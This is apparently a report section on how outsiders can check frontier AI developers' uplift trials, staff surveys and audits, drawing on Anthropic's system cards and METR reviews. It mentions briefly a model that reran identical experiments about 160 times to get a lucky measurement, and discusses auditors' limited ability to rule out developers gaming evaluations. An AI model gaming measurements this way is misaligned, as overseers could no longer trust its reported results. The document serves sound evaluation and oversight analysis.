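Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. This includes access to model versions without safeguards "where appropriate" (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). The Code doesn't define appropriate access, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether a few days with the ordinary product are enough. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access partly to settle such disagreements. They would reserve the deepest level for cases such as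 a large jump in a model's ability, or a release decision that depends on the test results.

Access is also of limited use to the public if the evaluator can't report what it finds. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. OpenAI's later protocols for its embedded assessors cover publication and disputes. Without such terms, an evaluator that got a much higher score than the developer might be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

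## Checking the results of human uplift trials

Unlike a benchmark, which needs only a model and a set of tasks, an uplift trial also needs people. An outsider can't repeat a task with the same people, because they learned from the first attempt. A repeat has to use new participants, so two honestly run trials of the same model can give different results by chance.

### From recruitment to grading

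A typical trial has five steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with the background that the threshold describes, such as novices with little laboratory experience.
2. They assign each person at random to a group that can use the model or to a control group that can't. The control group usually has ordinary internet access.
3. Both groups attempt the same task with the same time limit.
4. Graders score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from.
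5. The organisers compare the two groups' average scores or success rates.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more able than the other, though this can still happen in a small trial. As with a benchmark, a developer could get a low result without inventing data. It could recruit people so able that the control group did well unaided, give participants no practice with the model, or set a task so hard that almost nobody in either group finished. Honest organisers can also make any of these choices by mistake.

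The two common measures of uplift are the difference between the groups' average scores and the ratio between them. Suppose ten people with the model average 30%, and ten in the control group average 10%. The difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 3×. If one person in the control group who scored 50% had instead fallen ill and scored zero, the control average would drop to 5%. The difference would grow only to 25 points, but the ratio would double to 6×.

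Ratios are still useful. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 5%, the difference would be only four percentage points, but five times as many attempts would succeed. But ratios are least stable when people rarely succeed unaided, as with the most dangerous tasks.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic described the trial in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two contractors. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed.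 The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |

Anthropic concluded that a ratio of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards.

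The arithmetic supports that caution. With the Opus 4 group at 63%, lowering the control average from 25% to 22.5% raises the ratio from 2.53× to 2.8×. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would reduce the average by that much. Anthropic did not define the "± 13%". If it is the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.8× to 3.6×. Telling 2.53× from 2.8× would then take about 120 people in each group. If it is the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in the average, the 95% range is from below 1× to above 7×.

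The trial could cast doubt on the claim that Opus 4 was safe, but no result could have put the model above the upper threshold. The control group scored 25% and the maximum score was 100%, so uplift could not exceed 4×. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, no model could have met it either, because the model group would have needed to score 105%.

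Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore activated its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft, without settling whether Opus 4 needed them. It considered the trial alongside other evidence, including expert tests and virology tasks. Anthropic later said that because results had improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons.

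Under a rule like this, an imprecise trial should lead to more protection, provided the developer admits the imprecision. But if Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.5×, the public would have had no way to show that the figure was wrong. Outsiders could not see:

- the full instructions that participants received
- the plans they wrote
- Deloitte's grading rubric
- how Anthropic assigned people to groups
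- whether the graders knew which group a plan came from

The rubric had changed, so a reader needs both versions to tell how much of a change in the uplift ratio comes from the model and how much from the marking. Anthropic reported that Deloitte's updated version put the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53×. A score of 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success, since every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

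### Company trials in 2026

Anthropic's closest later equivalent, for Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Anthropic disclosed more about this trial than about the 2025 one, including the exact group sizes, but the control group of six was even smaller than the one in 2025.

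Such trials can be noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6, so the newer model appeared to help less. The Opus 4.5 groups could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The published averages can't show whether the difference in results came from these conditions or from chance.

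Several of Anthropic's more recent exercises rely on opinion rather than comparison with a control group. For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported that five three-person teams planning biological scenarios felt moderate to high uplift. It mentioned an internet-only control group in its chemical tests but didn't give the group's size or scores. In September Anthropic wrote that it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier.

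The November system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives results for two scenarios with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. An auditor can recompute an average from a control group's scores, but with an estimate like this can only ask the graders why they chose 15 days.

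### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people carry out laboratory work, which is harder than planning it. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

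The organisers gave 77 participants internet access and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. An independent statistician assigned participants using random numbers taken from a public US government service at times registered in advance, so an outsider could check that nobody had rigged the assignments. Two couriers collected samples under code numbers and shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing. Laboratory instruments measured most of the results, so these depended less on a grader's opinion than the score of a written plan does.

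The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models hindering novices, having no effect, or more than doubling their success rate. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

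Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. So few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On other measures, people with models did better. In the cell-culture task, for example, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

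The trial can't set an upper limit on what the models could contribute. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous procedure, so success in the trial would not have shown that they could complete a real project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

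The trial also had some ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers, paid for part of it and had a representative on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design. Participants also used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which usually requires the developers' help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found much more uplift: novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible because Zhang tested answers to complex problems, while the other trial tested laboratory work. But a developer could choose whichever kind of trial suited it. The 95% interval for Zhang's estimate, from 2.63 to 6.87, also includes both of Anthropic's 2025 thresholds.

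### Repeating METR's software trial

Software trials involve much less secrecy than biology trials, and METR has published the data from both of its trials. In the first, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, it estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought a real speed-up was likely but called its data "only very weak evidence" of its size.

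More developers than before refused to join METR's trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some developers started other work while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

Random assignment can't correct the bias that arises when developers choose which tasks enter the trial, because it happens after they choose. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them by 10% and the other two by 80%, cutting the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer leaves out the two tasks where AI helps most, even a perfect trial of the other eight will find a saving of only 10%.

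METR's difficulties arose because participants had come to dislike working without AI, as the control condition required. They had nothing to do with access, since METR ran both trials itself. The problem should spread to other fields as people get used to AI. It biases uplift estimates downwards, which makes a trigger less likely to fire. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed task.

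### Estimating uplift from published code volume

If people won't work without AI, an outsider might infer uplift from figures a company publishes anyway. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much AI had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers.

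Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, write and plan experiments. Kwa's simplest model, a standard one in economics called Cobb-Douglas, treats research as a combination of code and other work:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 50% and assumed that AI had not improved the other work. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, so AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

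The estimated uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether coding and other work are easy or hard to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so producing eight times the code must have taken a very large speed-up per hour of coding. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will have moved time towards coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same total. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

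The estimate depends more on other assumptions. Kwa chose 50% because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. At 30% the same formula gives 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. AI may also write longer code for the same result. Using data from METR's first software trial, Kwa estimated that developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimated uplift to about 2.

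Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed. His colleague Nate Rush found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be closer to 2.5 times than 8 times, and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.6.

Anyone can redo these calculations, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the eightfold increase or find out how much of the new code is useful. Even a confirmed figure would not show whether Anthropic had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because that threshold concerns overall progress, which depends on compute as well as people.

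### Four levels of checking

An outsider can read a trial's summary, audit its protocol, reanalyse its raw data or repeat it. The obstacles differ at each level.

| Level | Secrecy | Cost | Ageing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the summary | Hides the tasks, answers and rubric | Very low | The company may already have a stronger model |
| Auditing the protocol | Confines the work to people the developer trusts with dangerous material | Expert time | An audit after the trial is too late to fix its design |
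| Reanalysing raw data | Keeps dangerous answers and personal details out of public datasets | More expert time, especially to grade answers again | The data survive, but describe an old model |
| Repeating the trial | Requires the task and a model without safeguards | New participants, graders and perhaps a laboratory | The company may have withdrawn the model |

Someone who reads only a summary can spot a threshold that no score could reach, as in the Opus 4 trial, but can't tell whether a score was invented. An auditor who sees the protocol can find design faults that the summary doesn't show, such as a better-qualified control group. This kind of private access has already helped with another input. In a review that drew on non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's staff surveys was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

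With the raw data, an auditor could recompute the ratio, check whether it depended on one participant, and have new graders mark the plans without knowing which group each came from. Regrading every plan would take little work for a trial as small as Anthropic's in 2025. Researchers can also use public data to study questions that the original trial didn't address, as Kwa did by counting lines of code in the data from METR's trial. But reanalysis can't reveal participants whom the developer left out of the file.

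Only repeating a trial can show whether new participants would produce similar results. Anthropic's 2025 trial would be fairly cheap to repeat, since its three groups worked for two days at most. Outsiders would need the secret task and access to a model without safeguards, and a government institute could probably obtain both. The main obstacle to repeating Hong and colleagues' trial is cost, since its participants attended an average of 37 sessions and together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

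An exact repeat of that trial may also be impossible. The participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, when the companies released them, and the results came out six months after the last session. A new trial would probably use newer models, so finding more uplift would not show that the first trial was wrong.

Preregistration would make the two middle levels easier. The organisers record their main outcome, sample size and planned analysis before the trial starts, so they can't quietly switch to whichever measure gives the answer they want. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial and published their analysis code, so readers can see that the team later changed the statistical test and lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. The team made both changes before learning which participants had used the models, so it could not have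 chosen them to favour either group.

Their trial also followed CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials. Organisers who follow it report how they assigned participants, who knew the assignments and how many people dropped out. If Anthropic had reported its 2025 trial this way, readers would know whether the assignment was random, whether the graders knew who was in which group and probably what "± 13%" meant.

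Neither practice requires a company to publish a dangerous task. It could give the full protocol to a regulator and publish only a hash of it, which would reveal any later changes. A register of every trial would also let an auditor ask about any trial that never appeared in a system card.

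## Checking expert judgments and staff surveys

The uplift ratio in Anthropic's 2025 biology trial was below the company's threshold, but Anthropic still gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. Its staff had weighed the ratio against other evidence and found it inconclusive. An outsider with the raw data could recompute the ratio but could not reproduce the decision by calculation, because it relied on staff judgment.

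### How Anthropic decided on safeguards for Opus 4

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so Anthropic chose indirect evidence: the planning trial, three days of probing by biosecurity experts, long virology tasks and multiple-choice questions. Deloitte graded the trial, supplied the experts, helped develop the virology tasks and advised on which threats mattered most. Anthropic has published all of this, so any reader can see that the results are less independent of one another than they would seem from a list of the tests.

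The evidence besides the ratio was mixed. The biosecurity experts saw substantially more risk in some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw errors that would stop many attackers. Some outside testers said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. There is no formula for weighing an expert's impression against a ratio.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concluded that the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. This conclusion describes the strength of Anthropic's evidence, and it could be true whether or not Opus 4 could help an amateur. The policy at the time required the safeguards in cases of doubt, so applying them unnecessarily would mostly have cost Anthropic money. Outsiders had more reason to check the opposite conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with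 weaker protections after deciding that it could rule out the need for more.

Anthropic also had reasons for the decision besides test results. After releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to protect its next top model more strongly even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary, because it wanted to be ready in time and to start improving the safeguards. Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 didn't need them.

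Nine months later, in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk Opus 4 posed. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into laboratory work. The safeguards also make the risk harder to assess. If nobody ever makes a weapon with Opus 4's help, that could be because the safeguards worked or because the model was never capable of helping.

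Anthropic now requires the same safeguards as Opus 4's for every model with similar or greater general abilities, using automated tests to make the comparison. If the 2025 judgment was wrong, later decisions based on it repeat the error.

### Checking the process and checking the verdict

An outsider can often check how a group of experts reached a verdict. There should be records of whom the developer asked, how it chose them, the wording of the questions and how many people gave each answer. The outsider can also ask whether the experts stood to gain from a particular answer, and check whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasons.

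Checking the process behind an expert judgment will catch a developer that reports unanimous agreement when a third of the experts disagreed, but it will not show whether careful, honest experts are all mistaken. If experts predict that a model will fail a certain test next week, the result will show whether they were right. But if they judge that a model would not help a terrorist, there may never be an event that proves them wrong.

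Some triggers depend on whether a judgment has been made. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the threshold for automated research applied "at the point where we determine" that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Read literally, this made Anthropic's own determination the input. Anyone could confirm that the company had not made one, but they would learn little about the model by doing so.

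### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Earlier that month, Anthropic had relied heavily on judgment to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Under the policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. It scored 0.612 on one set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with the help of experimental tools. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours.

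Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether three months of better tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help.

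Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 of 16. The Risk Report said none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material, including the survey questions. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

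The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and its introduction told staff their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then sent follow-up direct messages only to people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

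One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

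| What an outsider might ask about the survey | Who could find out |
|---|---|
| How many people took part, and what did they first answer? | Anyone, from the system card |
| What were the title, framing and answer options? | METR, from the list of questions |
| Did all five people withdraw their first answers? | METR, because Anthropic told it |
| Did the follow-ups put pressure on anyone? | METR in part, from summaries |
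| Could the model have replaced a researcher within three months? | Nobody, unless someone had tried to build the replacement |

METR considered the small sample a minor problem. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because Anthropic had deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model. Its reason was that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

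Other weaknesses were in the published argument, where any reader could have found them. Anthropic had argued that risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if models ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

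METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's published case did not establish it. Some of METR's evidence came from after the release, so a reviewer asked to approve the model beforehand could not have used it. By the time the review came out in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

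The survey's result had limited consequences. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" and chose to publish the kind of safety case that crossing the threshold would have required. As with Opus 4, the company took a precaution without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Interviews about the jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview depended on judgments about past progress. The company tracks its models with an index that combines many benchmarks, and the index had started to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Because its threshold involved AI doubling the pace of progress, Anthropic had to work out whether people or AI had caused the speedup.

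Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence and "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more information.

The system card does not give the number of interviews or the questions. An auditor could ask for both and compare what people said with logs of how they used Claude during the work. The logs would be useful because researchers have a stake in getting credit for an advance and may not remember which ideas came from a model. But an auditor who found a useful suggestion from Claude in the logs would still have to judge how much it contributed to the advance.

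Anthropic also based an argument on its technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. It calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs compute, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. It did not give the formula. If progress rises with a fixed power of researchers' productivity, as in Kwa's model, these figures imply a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 1.3 times. With a power of 0.5, the same uplift would double progress. Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but they can't tell which power is right.

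Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This was the qualitative judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company wrote that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It published a few examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. This is poor research practice, but outsiders cannot tell from the example how often it happens.

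### Second panels, written reasons, forecasts and dissent

A second panel can show whether a verdict depended on the choice of experts. Someone other than the developer would have to pick its members, who would have to answer without knowing the first panel's view. On a question like tacit knowledge, where experts disagree, two panels might well reach opposite conclusions, and a regulator would then know not to rely on either alone. Two panels that agree could still both be wrong, particularly if the developer selected the evidence for both. Outsiders also have less experience with an unreleased model than staff do. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limits of models they had hardly used.

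Outsiders can find gaps in a company's written argument, as METR did in the Risk Report, but they can't tell from it whether the stated reasons were the ones behind the decision. Anthropic volunteered that it had planned the Opus 4 safeguards before it finished testing. If it had published only the test results, its explanation would have looked complete. Dated drafts and internal reviews would help an auditor find out what the company thought before it decided.

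Recorded probabilities make it possible to measure how good someone's judgment is. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. METR recommended that Anthropic's surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage.

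| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The February survey would have recorded both forecasts as the same answer. Scoring a forecast also requires a question that events will settle. Nobody can say whether better tools "could" have turned Opus 4.6 into a researcher within three months unless someone seriously tried. A better question would be whether the model will complete at least half of a named list of entry-level projects by a given date.

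Even with good questions, it takes many forecasts to expose overconfidence about rare events. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of 29 independent events whose true chance is 10%. There is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, but there would still be about a 25% chance of this if the expert's forecasts were accurate. There is no such record of forecasts and outcomes for catastrophes. Scores on questions about next month's test results can reveal who is generally overconfident, but someone who predicts test results well may still misjudge terrorists.

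Anthropic has made forecasts that nobody can score. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it said it expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. It gave no percentage or date, and it replaced the threshold later the same month.

Published dissent reveals disagreement that a summary leaves out, though a count of dissenters does not show whether they are right. In Anthropic's survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the participants, but this time it published the answers without doing so. Five of 18 is close to the five of 16 who first gave similar answers about Opus 4.6, yet the headline result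 for that model was zero. Dissent is informative only if people feel free to express it, so an outside body would do better to collect the answers anonymously.

### Judgment behind the numbers

Expert judgment is unavoidable, because numerical inputs rest on it too. The 0.6 limit on Anthropic's research tasks came from the judgment of the person who designed them. The company's capability index depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic called the index's greatest uncertainty. Even a total for training compute depends on someone deciding whether to count synthetic data.

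People can make the judgments behind a number before they see the result, and outsiders can later check how other judgments would have changed it. For example, anyone can see that a score of 0.612 would have been below a limit of 0.65. Anthropic tried three places for the break in its index and published the range of results, so readers can see how much the choice matters. Readers can't check an executive's overall impression this way.

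The February survey would have been more like a test if Anthropic had set a pass mark in advance. Anthropic expected a model at the threshold to get "many affirmative responses", but five out of 16 might or might not be many. If it had decided beforehand that four would be enough for the threshold to apply, choosing four would still have taken judgment, but anyone who saw the first answers could have worked out the result.

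The reply is more persuasive when the available tests have become too easy. Anthropic used the 0.6 limit only to decide which models needed a closer look. A strict trigger at 0.6 would have fired for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604, although METR agreed that even the later Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Employees who had used Opus 4.6 reported that it lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans, weaknesses that its score on the research tasks did not show.

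## When an auditor sees the evidence and the public does not

The public knows how Anthropic worded its February staff survey because METR read the questions and was free to describe them. Readers of METR's review trusted METR to have checked the survey instead of checking it themselves, as shareholders trust an accountant who has seen the ledgers.

In delegated checking, an auditor examines the input and the public judges whether to trust the auditor. Outsiders can ask whether the auditor is independent of the developer, what it saw, and whether it could publish what it found. The answers are mostly facts about contracts, money and staff, which are much easier to find out than whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research.

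An auditor's conduct sometimes shows how independent it is from the company it audits. When Anthropic prepared corrections to its February Risk Report, METR published an updated review but kept the original online and recommended that people read the original. An auditor controlled by the company would probably have quietly replaced the original.

Relying on an auditor still makes the public less likely to learn that a developer has misstated an input. Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor has an 80% chance of getting the evidence that would expose the misstatement, an 80% chance of then recognising it and an 80% chance of then being free to say so. The public would have only about an even chance of finding out (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

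### Assurance levels and compliance reviews

Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how far to rely on a particular audit.

| Level | How the auditor works | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and speaks mainly about one system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
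| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The recommended near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

A label like this helps only if the auditor's work justifies it, and most readers can't judge that. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

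A third-party compliance review is narrower, because the reviewer takes the company's safety framework as given and checks only whether the company followed it. For Anthropic, a reviewer could determine whether the company published its risk reports on time, ran the tests it had promised and got the required sign-off from its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Meeting minutes, dated files and a few interviews would settle most of this.

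A review of whether a company followed its framework can't show that the framework is strict enough. It is also of little use where the framework says "as appropriate", because almost any action would comply. A company could also follow every step and still reach the wrong verdict on a threshold that depends on judgment. To detect that error, someone has to examine the input itself, as METR did with Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

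### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic meets this threshold only if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would have without AI's help and twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this, reporting that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

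Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had the private version and used the figures in it to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators Anthropic tracks. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

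The public sentence reported the central estimate fairly, but readers could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2, which is well below the threshold of 2, or 1.97, which is only 1.5% below it. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic had left out its own doubt, an omission that only someone with both versions, such as an auditor, could have noticed.

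METR did not publish its findings until November 5, 113 days after the end of the period covered by the Risk Report. If Anthropic was by then progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously would have in more than seven months.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR did its main assessment from August 12 to October 29. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

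METR described the access as unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the access covered, which includes metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

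Accounts differ slightly on whether METR used unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR did not have "unrestricted access" to them, which could mean that it had some access. METR's list mentions benchmark scores for internal models but not use of the models themselves. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try them.

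METR therefore had to take those scores from Anthropic. Outsiders can re-run benchmarks on Anthropic's released models, but nobody outside the company could do this for the unreleased ones. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newer internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR also relied on Anthropic for dates. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, it used the day most employees got access to each. If a small change in such a date meant that a model took eleven months to reach a given score instead of twelve, the rate of progress would be 9% higher.

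This work had much of what assurance level AAL-2 calls for, since METR saw a great deal of non-public information, interviewed staff and asked about the company as a whole. But METR was far from able to rule out deception. After an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, METR had acknowledged that its own practices at that time would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them.

METR disclosed facts that bear on its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

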